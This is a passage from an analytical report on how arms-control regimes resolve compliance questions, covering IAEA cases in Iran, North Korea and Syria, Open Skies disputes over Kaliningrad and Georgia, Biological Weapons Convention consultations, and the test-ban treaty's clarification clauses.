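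The agency asked Iran to explain. Iran replied that "unintended fluctuations" might have occurred while it was starting 60% production in November 2022, or while workers were replacing a feed cylinder. Bloomberg made the finding public on 19 February, nine days before the agency reported to the Board. The Director General, Rafael Grossi, travelled to Tehran in early March and said afterwards that Iran had not accumulated uranium at the higher level. He also announced that inspections at Fordow would increase by half.

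The agency closed the matter in its report of 31 May. It found the information Iran had provided "not inconsistent" with the explanation, and it had no further questions "at this stage". That wording is weaker than a confirmation, because it means only that the agency had found nothing to contradict an accident. It also lets the agency reopen the question later. The United States kept the same option when it accepted the Soviet account of the launch-control silos.

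The process took a little over four months. The undeclared piping was a separate problem, even though the particles had an innocent explanation. Iran should have notified the agency before changing the piping, as the agency said publicly in early February.

The agency did not use complementary access, because Iran had stopped applying its Additional Protocol in February 2021. It could settle the question with its ordinary powers because Fordow was a declared plant that inspectors visited often. If Iran had been producing uranium enriched to 84% in quantity, it would have needed to hide the product from those inspectors.

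### Romania's invitation and North Korea's refusal

In February 1992 the Board reaffirmed that the agency could use special inspections to look for undeclared material. The first case, in Romania the same year, was easy because the government that had replaced the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu asked for the inspection itself. It wanted to clear up a 1985 experiment in which scientists had secretly separated about 100 milligrams of plutonium. The Board reported the breach to the Security Council for information only. This did Romania little harm, since Romanians had already overthrown the government responsible.

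In May 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium from damaged reactor fuel, in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors took samples from the plant and its waste. Plutonium changes in composition as it ages, so a laboratory can estimate when it was separated. The results pointed to several operations over at least three years, and the waste did not match the plutonium North Korea had shown inspectors. North Korea might therefore have had more plutonium than it declared.

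The United States gave the IAEA satellite images of two undeclared sites that appeared to hold nuclear waste. That waste could have settled how much plutonium North Korea had. North Korea said they were military sites with no nuclear purpose. After months of questions and six rounds of inspections, Director General Hans Blix formally requested a special inspection of both sites on 9 February 1993, and North Korea refused. On 25 February, the Board gave North Korea a month to comply.

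North Korea announced on 12 March that it would leave the NPT. The Board found it in noncompliance on 1 April and referred the case to the Security Council, which in May called on North Korea to let the inspectors in. The Council imposed no penalty. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, a day before it would have taken effect, and in 1994 it agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium programme. The deal postponed a full accounting of its past nuclear activities, and inspectors never saw the two sites. After the deal collapsed in 2002, North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

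IAEA staff needed only a few samples to detect that North Korea's declaration was false, and the same samples contradicted its innocent explanation. But the right to a special inspection turned out to work only with a state that still wanted to be in the treaty.

### Dair Alzour, where the agency never requested one

Israeli aircraft destroyed a building at Dair Alzour, in eastern Syria, in September 2007. In April 2008 the United States told the agency that the building had been a nuclear reactor, built with North Korean help. Syria said it had been an ordinary military building. Syria let inspectors visit once, in June 2008, after clearing the rubble and putting up another structure. The inspectors' samples contained particles of processed natural uranium. Syria suggested that the particles came from Israeli munitions, which the agency thought unlikely.

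Syria then refused further visits to Dair Alzour and to three other places that the agency suspected were connected to it. Syria had no Additional Protocol, so the agency could not demand complementary access. The agency had the authority to request a special inspection, and some arms control specialists urged it to do so, but it never did. North Korea's earlier refusal probably influenced the decision, because another refusal would have further weakened the agency's special inspection power. Inspectors might also have found little on a second visit, because Syria had already cleaned the site.

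In May 2011 the IAEA concluded, without a special inspection, that the building was very likely a reactor that Syria should have declared. In June its Board found Syria in noncompliance by 17 votes to 6, with 11 abstentions, and referred it to the Security Council, which took no action. The case then made little progress for more than a decade. As late as August 2023, the agency had received no new information that affected its assessment, according to its *Safeguards Statement for 2023* (2024).

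The Syrian government that had been refusing fell in December 2024. In August 2026 its successors took inspectors to Dair Alzour and to a second site whose location the agency has not disclosed (Hürriyet Daily News, *Syria no longer under UN nuclear watchdog probe*). Grossi described the Dair Alzour facility as a nearly complete reactor that the old government had built in secret. The agency told its members that it had resolved all its outstanding questions (The Jerusalem Post, *IAEA board resolves issues over past Syrian nuclear activities*). On 9 September the Board closed the case and removed the noncompliance item from its agenda, as Syria's state news agency reported (Jairoudieh (2026), *IAEA board removes Syria nuclear non-compliance item from agenda*).

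Nineteen years had passed since the bombing. The agency had been right in 2011, and its patience allowed a new government to close the matter. But the procedure had not produced an answer from the government that built the reactor.

### The undeclared locations in Iran

Iran's case has involved almost every step. In 2019 the agency asked about possible undeclared nuclear material and activities, under both paragraph 69 and Article 4.d. Inspectors took samples that year at Turquzabad, a warehouse district near Tehran. In January 2020 they requested complementary access to two more places, Varamin and one known as "Marivan". Iran refused, saying that the requests were based on fabricated intelligence. In June the Board called on Iran to cooperate. Iran agreed in late August, seven months after the agency had requested access that requires 24 hours' notice.

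The IAEA Director General later told the Board that inspectors had found man-made uranium particles at all three places. The agency saw no point in visiting a fourth location, Lavisan-Shian, because Iran had razed it years earlier. After Iran stopped applying the protocol in February 2021, the agency could no longer request complementary access (IAEA, 2024) and had to rely on questions and meetings.

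The questions produced one partial success. In March 2023 Iran and the agency agreed on a joint statement about the open issues. Iran then suggested that the particles at Marivan might have come from a mine that a foreign organisation had once operated there. The agency declared the question of the particles "no longer outstanding at this stage", but still held that undeclared nuclear work had taken place at Marivan. By the end of 2023 Grossi was complaining that Iran appeared to have "frozen" the joint statement.

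In November 2024 the Board asked for a full assessment. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), dated 31 May, concluded that Iran had given no technically credible explanation for the material and activities at Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad. It assessed that the three locations had been part of an undeclared, structured nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s. On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in noncompliance by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions, but did not set a date for reporting the finding to the Security Council.

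The finding concerned Iran's failure to cooperate since 2019 over old activities. It was not a finding that Iran was building a bomb in 2025, though it is easy to misread that way because Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites the next morning and the United States joined in nine days later. On the day of the vote, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to see it on 13 June but had to cancel. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes a confidential report in which the agency says it still does not know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material.

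Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA by law in July 2025. Grossi responded that Iran could not suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances (IAEA, 2025). By November, inspectors had returned to many of the facilities that the strikes had not damaged, but not to the bombed ones (IAEA, 2025). The U.S. government's *U.S. Statement* (2025) noted that earlier Security Council resolutions against Iran had also come back into force. France, Germany and Britain had triggered their return through the 2015 nuclear deal, so the Board's June finding did not cause it.

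The United States and Israel began another round of strikes in February 2026. An interim peace accord in June briefly seemed to offer a way for inspectors to return. Grossi said it gave them access, while an Iranian deputy foreign minister said there were no plans to admit them (Kelly (2026), in *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says*). Grossi wanted to check first whether the agency's seals on the enriched uranium were intact and whether any of the uranium was missing.

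That had not happened by late November. The agency's only inspections in the previous quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026). The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said nothing technical prevented a visit.

Iran told the agency that it could not discuss monitoring while the American president was threatening further attacks on its nuclear facilities (Liechtenstein, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat*, 2026). Its ambassador in Vienna, Reza Najafi, said that blaming Iran for the interruption would reverse cause and effect (Press TV, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026). Iran's fear is reasonable, since a record of where the uranium is would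 also help an attacker choose targets. But that fear does not explain why Iran gave no credible account of Varamin and Turquzabad in the six years before the bombing.

### Does it help that a technical body asks?

A popular explanation for the agency's record is that states will answer its engineers when they would not answer a rival government. This is partly true, because a state can correct a declaration for the agency without conceding anything to an enemy and without the other members watching. The agency can also judge whether an answer is good, a task that neither the US-Soviet commission nor Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention assigned to anyone.

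Iran offers a fairly clean test of whether the outcome depends on who asks the questions, because the IAEA was asking the same government about two matters in the same months of 2023. The agency closed the question of the Fordow particles in a little over four months but never closed the ones about Varamin and Turquzabad. Since the same agency was asking in both cases, its identity cannot explain the difference.

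The questions about Fordow and the old locations differed in two ways. Inspectors went to Fordow regularly and could check Iran's explanation, whereas at the old locations they had only a handful of samples and Iran could delay. Iran also had much less to lose by answering honestly about Fordow, assuming that the spike was an accident. An honest answer about Varamin would probably have meant admitting to a secret programme that Iran had denied for two decades. Romania in 1992 and Syria in 2026 could make such admissions because their governments had changed.

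The agency's overall record also makes the procedure look more effective than it is. Most of its questions go to states that have nothing to hide and want a clean yearly conclusion, and these states would probably answer another government too, though less quickly. In North Korea, Syria and Iran, where the answers mattered most, the agency's technical standing did not keep the governments answering its questions.

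A state under pressure also stops treating the agency as neutral. Much of the evidence in the hard cases came from other governments. The United States supplied the images of North Korea, and Israel's prime minister publicly named Turquzabad as a secret nuclear warehouse months before inspectors went there. In 2023 Iran withdrew its acceptance of several experienced inspectors. It was entitled to do so, but the agency said this seriously affected the agency's work. In November 2026 Iran's foreign ministry accused the agency of one-sided reporting (Xinhua's *Iran says improved cooperation with IAEA unlikely under current circumstances* (2026)). Iran had also written to the agency about confidentiality after Washington offered up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear programme.

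A technical body is still useful after a state stops answering its questions, because it keeps its records of the case. The agency still had its samples and questions about Dair Alzour when a cooperative government took power. But waiting works better for a ruined reactor than for material that someone can move. Before the strikes of June 2025, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%, enough for as many as ten bombs if enriched further. The agency's guidelines call for verifying such material every month, but by November 2026 it had been unable to do so for seventeen months.

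## The Open Skies Consultative Commission

Members of the Treaty on Open Skies check each other directly, by flying unarmed aircraft with cameras over each other's territory. They have no inspectorate like the IAEA's to ask questions for them, and they take complaints to the Open Skies Consultative Commission, where every member has a veto. The treaty was signed in March 1992 and entered into force in January 2002. At its height it had 34 members in Europe, North America and northern Asia, including the United States and Russia.

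### How the flights work

Each member must accept a set number of flights a year and may conduct up to the same number over others. The annex *Quotas and Maximum Flight Distances* sets this quota at 42 for the United States, 42 for Russia and Belarus together, and as few as 2 for Portugal. Under the *Treaty on Open Skies* (1992), the observing state must give at least 72 hours' notice of its arrival, but it submits its flight plan only after landing. The host then has four hours to accept the plan or propose changes, and the flight can begin 24 hours after the observers submit the plan. The route may include any point in the country. Host officials fly on the aircraft, and the cameras' resolution may be no better than 30 cm. Every member can get copies of the images.

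A host may prohibit a flight that breaks the treaty's rules, but it must send every member a written explanation within seven days. If the host and the observing state can't agree on a route within eight hours, the observing state may cancel without the flight counting against its quota. According to the *Statement of the Spokesman of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Turkey* (2016), a Russian flight over Turkey in February 2016 did not take place because the two governments could not agree on the plan.

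Members also used the flights to settle doubts about each other's forces. In summer 2014, Ukraine and Western governments said that Russia was massing troops near the Ukrainian border. The Russian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Treaty on Open Skies* (2020), a set of questions and answers, says that Russia allowed 19 flights in the area and that the images proved there was no build-up. But Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Broken Treaties, Closing Skies* (2015) reports that in June 2015 Rose Gottemoeller, by then a US under secretary of state, said the United States had been unable to fly near the border since a civilian airliner was shot down there the year before.

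### A commission where any member can object

The Open Skies Consultative Commission holds monthly plenary meetings in Vienna. It has adopted more than 90 decisions, according to *Open Skies Consultative Commission*, a page from the OSCE, the European security organisation that hosts it. Any member can put any issue on the agenda. The treaty requires the commission to consider questions of compliance and to "seek to resolve ambiguities and differences of interpretation", which is close to the mandate of New START's commission. It decides by consensus, meaning that no member objects. Article X, which created the commission, sets no deadline for an answer and provides no investigators.

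Four informal expert groups do much of the detailed work. They deal with sensors, aircraft certification, notification formats, and rules and procedures. Graef (2020), in *Saving the Open Skies Treaty*, describes how the sensor group began working in 2005 on a way to certify infrared scanners so that their resolution would always match the treaty's limit of 50 cm. The group was also essential to the change from film to digital cameras.

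The treaty has a separate procedure for doubts about equipment. If a member suspects that a sensor on another member's aircraft no longer matches the certified version, it notifies all the members. The aircraft's owner must repair, adjust or replace the sensor as necessary and, if asked, demonstrate on a flight that it matches. The question goes to the commission only if doubts remain. The owner has to fix the fault whether or not anyone suspects cheating, so it can make the repair without answering an accusation.

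These technical questions were easier to settle because the members had agreed on a test, in which an aircraft flies over a calibration target and experts measure the resolution of the picture. The consensus rule still allowed one government to delay a decision. Russia says that in September 2013 the United States alone refused to approve the digital cameras on a Russian An-30B aircraft, gave no explanation, and agreed eight months later. According to *U.S. Conducts Special Open Skies Flight* (Reif, 2019), the United States declined to certify another Russian aircraft with a new digital camera in September 2018, then reversed the decision within days.

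### Fourteen years over Chechnya

In 2002 Russia restricted the altitude of flights over Chechnya, where it was fighting separatists, and gave flight safety as a reason. The restriction was still in place in 2015, according to a US compliance report that the blog Vessel of Interest (2016) appears to reproduce. The Congressional Research Service (2016), citing the State Department, described the problem as a refusal of access to Chechnya and nearby areas.

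*Goodbye, Open Skies* (Graef, 2020) reports that the members settled the dispute in 2016. That same year, the United States opened all its island territories to Russian flights, as Russia had repeatedly asked. The timing suggests a bargain, though Graef does not describe it as one. Russia also had less reason to keep the restriction by then, because the main fighting in Chechnya had ended years earlier. The case shows that diplomacy could remove a restriction, but observers went fourteen years without normal access to a war zone and its aftermath.

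### The 500-kilometre limit over Kaliningrad

Kaliningrad is a heavily militarised region of Russia between Poland and Lithuania, separate from the rest of Russia. Observers reached it on flights that left from Kubinka, an airfield near Moscow, and could cover up to 5,500 km in total. In June 2014, Russia announced that no flight could cover more than 500 km over Kaliningrad.

The Russian foreign ministry says that between 2012 and 2014 some members had flown about 1,600 km back and forth over the region, and that this disrupted its only international airport and cost a good deal of money. It says Russia had first tried to agree on some restraint. The best-known case was a Polish flight in spring 2014. In Deep Cuts' *How to fix, preserve and strengthen the Open Skies Treaty* (2020), Bell, Richter and Zagorski accept that it effectively shut down civilian traffic, but point out that Russia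 had approved the flight plan and had its own people on board. The treaty gives observation flights priority over regular air traffic, so a disrupted airport was not in itself a reason to shorten them.

Russia argued that a member may designate additional airfields and set a maximum flight distance for each, citing Annex E of the treaty and the commission's Decision 3/04. It also said that the United States had set a precedent with a separate distance for Alaska. The other members answered that the treaty already fixed the distance for flights from Kubinka and did not let Russia set a lower limit for one part of the route. Deep Cuts agrees that no treaty mechanism allows such a unilateral restriction, but notes that the treaty adjusts flight distances to the size of the area, down to 250 km for the Faroe Islands.

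The two sides also disagreed about how much of the region an observer could see. The United States said that full coverage needed about twice the distance. Russia said that a single flight could reach any point in the region and could photograph between 77 and 98 per cent of it, assuming the widest possible camera view.

Kaliningrad covers about 15,000 square kilometres, so an aircraft flying 500 km would have to photograph a strip 30 km wide to cover all of it, even with no overlap. This may be possible on a clear day, because the treaty allows cameras to photograph up to 50 km on each side. An aircraft that has to fly below the clouds can photograph only a much narrower strip. On a 1,000 km flight, the strip would need to be only 15 km wide. The United States estimated that this distance was enough for full coverage, so a limit of about 1,000 km would have given observers what they needed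 by that estimate, while shortening the flights Russia had complained about by more than a third.

Members did not agree on any such figure. According to MEMRI's *Moscow Slams Washington Concerns Over Russia's Implementation Of Open Skies Treaty*, Russian officials ruled out unilateral concessions under pressure, but one of them, Mikhail Ulyanov, called for a compromise because the treaty was open to different interpretations.

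### Reciprocal countermeasures

The Moscow Times (2017) reported that the United States accused Russia in June 2017 of violating the treaty over Kaliningrad. The State Department's annual compliance reports had expressed serious concerns since 2005 without formally finding a violation. The first report to formally find one came out in April 2018, according to Davis in *The withdrawal of the United States from the Treaty on Open Skies*.

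In 2017 the United States also limited Russian flights over Hawaii to 900 km, restricted flights over Alaska, and stopped letting Russian crews stay overnight at two air force bases. These measures were reversible and were meant to bring Russia back into compliance. Starting on 1 January 2018, Russia responded by reducing the number of its airfields that American observation aircraft could use.

The countermeasures did not remove the Kaliningrad limit, and they gave Russia complaints of its own to raise whenever anyone mentioned that limit. Russia argued that the treaty allowed no separate limit for flights from the Hawaiian airfield and that a correctly calculated one would have been at least 1,160 km. It also said that the loss of overnight stops endangered flight safety. Each government could now offer to lift its restrictions if the other did so first.

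In February 2020 Russia let a joint American, Estonian and Lithuanian flight cover 505 km over Kaliningrad. *Critics Question U.S. Open Skies Complaints* (Reif and Bugos, 2020) reports that the American ambassador to the OSCE called the flight "very cooperative". Christopher Ford, the critic of the US-Soviet commission and by then an assistant secretary of state, replied that a slightly longer flight only showed that Russia treated its obligations as "guidelines or options". The five extra kilometres made almost no difference to what the observers could see, but the flight showed that Russia could make an exception without closing the airport, which weakened its case for a fixed limit.

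### Georgia and the lost season of 2018

Russia recognised Abkhazia and South Ossetia, two breakaway regions of Georgia, as independent states after its war with Georgia in August 2008. The treaty forbids flights within 10 km of the border with a country that is not a member. From May 2010 Russia applied this rule to its borders with the two regions. No other member accepted that reading, because they all considered the regions part of Georgia, which is a member. In April 2012 Georgia stopped admitting Russian flights, which the treaty does not allow either.

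The 10 km rule prevented very little observation. The border strip makes up 0.02 per cent of Russia's territory, by Russia's count, and a suitable camera can photograph it from outside. But accepting the rule would have meant treating Abkhazia and South Ossetia as states, and a commission of arms control officials could not decide whether they were. Until 2011 Russia and Georgia had avoided the question by flying over each other with Britain as a partner. Graef suggests returning to that practice, with a statement that the flights do not affect the regions' legal status.

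The dispute then stopped everyone's regular flights. Members agree each autumn on who may fly over whom in the following year. For some time, the United States and its allies had used up Georgia's quota early in these talks, so Russia could not request a flight there. In October 2017, amid some confusion, Russia did make a request, according to Deep Cuts. Georgia objected, and without consensus no regular flights took place in 2018. The only flight that year was a special one over Ukraine on 6 December, at Ukraine's request, after Russia had attacked Ukrainian naval vessels. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Reverses Course on Open Skies Treaty* quotes a speaker who said the United States could live without the data, but that the loss hurt the 32 other countries without similar resources.

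A rule in Article III of the treaty might have prevented this. If members cannot agree on a state's quotas within three weeks, the previous year's distribution for that state stays in force. It is unclear why members did not use this rule in 2018. An AI chip agreement whose monitoring depended on a new consensus every year could deadlock in the same way, unless it had a fallback that took effect automatically.

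In spring 2018, Russia offered to open the border strip if Georgia admitted Russian aircraft, but Georgia did not. Members agreed on quotas for 2019 that October, and Russia did not ask for a flight over Georgia. In April 2019, Russia again refused access to the strip, this time to a flight by Sweden, Germany and the United States.

### A flight over a military exercise

In September 2019 the United States and Canada planned a flight in two segments, the second passing over a large Russian exercise called Tsentr-2019. Russia approved the whole plan, but on 20 September its air traffic controllers banned the second segment, saying they could not keep the airspace safe with so many aircraft and air defence units involved. Russia says it offered other dates and extra time, and that the observers turned down the offer. The United States called the ban a violation.

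Safety may have been a real concern, but the treaty has rules for dangerous airspace. The host has to identify the hazard and then coordinate or suspend the dangerous activity, or propose another altitude, route or time. Air traffic control can order a change during a flight because of *force majeure*, an event outside the host's control. An exercise that Russia had scheduled itself does not seem to fit that description. The United States had made a similar complaint in 2014, when Russia diverted a flight because an important person was travelling. A new date after the exercise would also have been a poor substitute, because the observers would have missed what they wanted to see.

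### Could diplomacy have settled these disputes?

On 21 May 2020 the United States announced that it would leave the treaty, mainly because of Russian violations. It said it might reconsider if Russia returned to full compliance. Most other members shared the American concerns about Russia, but none of them thought the breaches justified ending the treaty.

Four Democratic senators called that month's decision a mistake because diplomacy had already worked in the case of Chechnya. Deep Cuts had proposed several ways to settle the Kaliningrad dispute, such as splitting a long flight into shorter ones with breaks, or making Kaliningrad's airport a starting point with its own distance limit. Another suggestion was to trade an agreed flight distance over Kaliningrad for an end to the American restrictions on Alaska and Hawaii.

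The opposing view is that the consensus rule favored whichever party obstructed. Trachtenberg (2018), a Pentagon official, told the Senate that it would be irresponsible to ignore Russia's infractions. Russia could keep its limit on flights over Kaliningrad for as long as it liked, because it controlled the airspace and could block any decision against it. Georgia could use the same rule to keep Russian aircraft out, because flights needed a new agreement every year and its objection was enough to prevent one. Turkey used its veto to keep Cyprus from joining the treaty.

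The diplomatic argument is convincing for Kaliningrad, where the two sides disagreed by a few hundred kilometres on a question that engineers could largely answer. It is weaker for Georgia, where a solution required one government to make concessions over what it considered its own territory. Critics of consensus are also right that the obstructing party lost very little by delaying. A majority vote could have produced a ruling on the 500-kilometre limit, but Russia could still have refused to let the aircraft fly further.

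### What remains of the treaty

The American withdrawal took effect on 22 November 2020. Russia then worried that NATO countries would pass images of its territory to Washington, and on 11 December it proposed new data rules to the commission, which was due to discuss them further on 25 January. On 22 December, without waiting for that meeting, Russia sent a diplomatic note asking the other members to accept its proposal in legally binding form by 1 January, and said that otherwise it would begin to withdraw. *The withdrawal of Russia from the Treaty on Open Skies* calls the note unexpected. Sixteen European states rejected the demand but offered to continue talks in the commission. In May 2021 the Biden administration told Russia that the United States would not rejoin, and Russia left on 18 December 2021 with its limit over Kaliningrad still in place.

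The remaining 32 members can no longer fly over the United States or Russia. About a third of all flights had gone over Russia and Belarus, and NATO members do not observe each other, which leaves many members with few places they want to photograph. In October 2021 the members failed to agree on quotas for 2022, after Russia refused some members' requests to fly over it. Belarus, still a member, decided neither to make nor to receive flights in 2022, and Sweden stopped leasing its aircraft to others.

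Supporters have suggested using the aircraft to monitor the environment or help after disasters. In July 2021, Germany used its new Open Skies aircraft to photograph flood damage in the west of the country, outside the treaty's framework. The commission continues to meet every month in Vienna, and its tasks still include compliance and the yearly quotas.

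## Biological weapons meetings and the test-ban treaty's 48-hour clause

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of germs and toxins as weapons, but it has no inspectors and no standing commission like the one in Vienna. Its members have twice tried and failed to negotiate an inspection system. A small Implementation Support Unit organises their meetings and collects voluntary reports on laboratories and past weapons programmes, but it has no authority to judge whether anyone is complying. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has a worldwide network of sensors and gives a government only 48 hours to answer a question about a suspected test, but it has never entered into force.

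### A meeting within 60 days

Under Article V of the Biological Weapons Convention, members promise to consult one another and cooperate in solving "any problems" with the convention's objective or application. A state can therefore raise a problem without suspecting a violation. The article sets no procedure or deadlines, so members added both at their review conferences, held about every five years.

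The procedure developed in stages, according to the UNOG Library, the UN's library in Geneva. The first review conference gave every member the right to request a consultative meeting of experts. In 1986 members added a right to ask for specialised assistance through the UN. In 1991 they set a timetable, with an informal meeting on arrangements within 30 days of a request and the formal meeting within 60. A member sends its request to Britain, Russia or the United States, the treaty's depositaries, or official keepers.

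This timetable applies to the meeting but sets no deadline for answers. Members should make every effort to reach consensus before they vote on substantive matters. A state that believes another has broken the convention can also complain under Article VI to the UN Security Council, where a permanent member can veto an investigation.

Members have held only two formal meetings, in 1997 and 2022. Neither dealt with the most serious known case, the secret Soviet weapons programme. The United States questioned Moscow privately about an anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk in 1979. In 1992 Britain, Russia and the United States agreed to visit each other's sites, but Chalmers and Wingo report that this arrangement had collapsed by 1995 over unanswered questions, Russian counter-allegations and demands for reciprocity.

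### Cuba's crop pest

In December 1996 Cuba detected an outbreak of *Thrips palmi*, an insect that damages crops. A few months earlier, a Cuban airline pilot had reported that an American S2R aircraft was releasing a substance over the island. The United States said its pilot had released smoke to make himself visible to the Cuban aircraft. Cuba accused the United States of "biological aggression" and in June 1997 asked Russia to convene a meeting.

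Representatives of 81 members met in Geneva from 25 to 27 August. A British ambassador chaired the meeting, and the vice-chairs came from six other countries, including Iran and Russia. Cuba and the United States each had 30 minutes to present a case, and both then made further statements.

Cuba argued that the insect had never been found there before and that the size of the population suggested it had arrived at about the time of the flight. It added that the aircraft had spraying equipment for destroying crops. The United States produced the flight manifest and the aircraft's specifications to show that the herbicide tanks would have been full of fuel. It also offered other explanations for the outbreak, such as strong winds from the Bahamas, travel and trade.

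Several states said there had been too little time to resolve the ambiguities, so the meeting gave members until 27 September to comment in writing. UNIDIR's *The Past, Present and Future of BWC Article V Consultations* (2022) records that thirteen did. Only North Korea concluded that the United States had broken the convention. The others found the evidence insufficient or could not decide. The chair and vice-chairs then consulted both governments again and reported that it had "not proved possible to reach a definitive conclusion" because of the technical complexity of the subject and the passage of time.

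Cuba took the matter no further. Chalmers and Wingo suspect that the request was partly a political gesture, which had served its purpose once Cuba aired the accusation. Cuba never asked for specialised assistance, which fits this reading. UNIDIR suggests that the World Meteorological Organization or the Food and Agriculture Organization could have provided it, and their experts could have tested the American theory about the wind or the Cuban one about the age of the outbreak. But Cuba also had little reason to expect success after only one government had taken its side, and by then about a year had passed since the flight.

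### Russia's questions about laboratories in Ukraine

The second meeting concerned biological laboratories in Ukraine that the US Defense Department had supported through a programme to reduce threats from former Soviet weapons. After invading Ukraine in February 2022, Russia alleged that the laboratories were part of a weapons effort. According to SIPRI (2023), the Stockholm peace research institute, Russia compiled a dossier that eventually exceeded 300 pages and took it to the Security Council three times by the end of May. Its accusations won little support, and on 29 June it requested an Article V meeting.

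Britain made the arrangements because it was the only depositary not involved in the dispute. The informal meeting took place on day 28 and the formal one opened on day 58, so both met their deadlines. But members did not hear Russia's case until 5 September, 68 days after the request.

Russia argued that military funding for the laboratories was itself suspicious and that much of their research was of little use to public health in Ukraine. It said that an institute in Ukraine held more strains of cholera and anthrax than peaceful work required. It also objected to research on diseases in bats and migratory birds, and to a 2015 American patent for a drone that could release mosquitoes. It attached 184 pages of scanned documents, including internal Ukrainian government letters.

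Ukraine and the United States sent scientists and legal advisers to explain the projects. They described the support Ukraine had received and said Russia had misread some of the agreements. The United States said it had not listed the Ukrainian projects in its voluntary reports because those reports cover only activities on a country's own territory. Both governments pointed to Russian research and patents very similar to the ones Russia was complaining about. They did not answer every question separately, but Chalmers and Wingo judge that the two governments addressed every area of concern.

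Russia kept adding questions and repeating ones that the other two had already addressed. It submitted 23 working papers, 13 of them versions of its original questions. Some of the evidence was also poor. The United States had earlier complained that some documents were too blurred to read and invited Russia to send better copies, but Russia moved to call the meeting instead. A small delegation would have struggled to check all this in a week, and the meeting had no technical staff to check it for everyone.

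The BWC Formal Consultative Meeting's *Final report* (2022) lists 89 participating members, 42 of which gave national statements. The members met in private and kept no summary records, although states could publish their own papers. According to the report, members agreed that the procedure had been followed correctly but reached no consensus on the outcome.

Russia and seven other states, including China and Cuba, then declared that the questions remained unresolved and called for the Security Council to take them up. The United States said this statement had been circulating before the meeting began. If so, no answer could have changed the signatories' conclusion. On 2 November the Security Council rejected a Russian resolution to investigate. Only Russia and China voted for it. Britain, France and the United States voted against, and the other ten members abstained. A resolution needs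 nine votes, so this one would have failed even without a veto.

More information would probably not have settled the dispute, because nobody denied that the laboratories existed or that Washington had supported them. The disagreement was about their purpose, and a laboratory may need dangerous strains for diagnosis or vaccine research. Inspectors could have counted the strains and examined the work, which would have tested some of Russia's claims better than scanned letters could. Members have since returned to verification, one of the subjects in the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025).

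### Three ways to ask about a nuclear test

The test-ban treaty prohibits all nuclear explosions. The UN General Assembly adopted it in 1996, but it can enter into force only after 44 named states ratify it. When Russia revoked its ratification in 2023, the number of those states that had not ratified rose from eight to nine. A preparatory commission has meanwhile built most of a monitoring system that will have 337 facilities. Chalmers and Wingo cite an American scientific assessment that a state wanting a 90% chance of evading the system's seismic network would have to keep its test below the equivalent of 100 tons of conventional explosive.

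The system sends its data to governments. Its staff are not allowed to say whether a state has complied, so each government must draw its own conclusion and decide whether to ask questions. The treaty text published by the test-ban organisation (CTBTO, 2022) gives governments three ways to ask them.

| Whom a state asks | Time limit | Who learns of the request |
|---|---|---|
| The other government | 48 hours for the answer | The two governments, unless one of them informs the organisation |
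| The Director-General, for relevant information that the staff hold | None | The Executive Council, if the state that asked wants this |
| The other government, through the Executive Council | 24 hours to forward the question, 48 to answer it and 24 to pass the answer back, or 96 in all | All members |

If the answer that comes through the Council is inadequate, the state can have the Council ask again, and after that it can request a Council meeting. The treaty sets no separate deadline for the second answer.

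The first answer is due in a fifth of the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. This is reasonable for a simple denial, since a government should know whether it has set off a nuclear device. Explaining an accident at a mine, or an experiment that released more energy than planned, could take longer. Declassified American intelligence describes such an experiment, a "mishap" in China in 1993. The treaty reduces the need for such explanations by inviting states to give notice of large chemical explosions that could be mistaken for nuclear tests.

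The Council can penalise a state for a frivolous inspection request, but the treaty has no similar penalty for frivolous questions. A government could therefore send another government a long series of questions, as Russia did in 2022, and each would have a 48-hour deadline.

### Does clarification have to come first?

Negotiators argued for three years over whether a state should have to seek clarification before it could request an on-site inspection. *Unfinished Business* (Johnson 2009) recounts that China, India, Israel and Pakistan wanted this step to be compulsory. They saw inspections as a last resort and feared that others would use them for spying. Israel was particularly worried about requests from hostile neighbours to visit its nuclear facility at Dimona. The United States, Britain and France wanted inspectors to arrive quickly, because some evidence of an underground explosion,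 such as aftershocks and radioactive xenon gas, soon disappears.

Israel wanted ten days of consultation before a request could reach the Council. China proposed up to three days of consultation, followed by up to three weeks of consideration and preparation. China's own experts said that one form of xenon would disappear after two weeks, so under its plan inspectors could have arrived too late to find any. They could still have looked for longer-lasting traces, such as radioactive argon, craters and underground cavities.

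The final text says that states "should, whenever possible, first make every effort" to clarify a concern, but this does not affect their right to request an inspection. FAS's *Article IV*, an American analysis of the treaty, concludes that clarification is therefore optional for the state requesting an inspection. But that state has to tell the Council members whose votes it needs what came of any attempt to clarify the concern, or why it did not make one.

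The negotiators also found a way to seek clarification without delaying the inspection. The Director-General must ask the suspected state for an explanation as soon as an inspection request arrives. The state has 72 hours to reply, and the Council must decide on the inspection within 96 hours of the inspection request. If the question takes six hours to reach the state and the state uses all its time, the Council has 18 hours left to consider the reply. But the Council may vote sooner, so a state with a good explanation has a reason to send it early.

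If the Council approves, inspectors must arrive within six days of the request. A state that first used the 96-hour route and then requested an inspection could have inspectors in the country on the tenth day, which would leave about four days to look for the xenon. The compromise saves the four days spent on the 96-hour route and still gives the suspected state a chance to explain.

The wording left some of the dispute unresolved because it doesn't define when clarification is "possible" or what counts as "every effort". In 2002 a working group of the preparatory commission began drafting guidelines, forms and template letters for the procedure. It shelved the work a year later, and Chalmers and Wingo found in 2024 that nobody had continued it. The treaty can't enter into force until India, Israel and Pakistan, among others, ratify it, so their views on the clause still matter.

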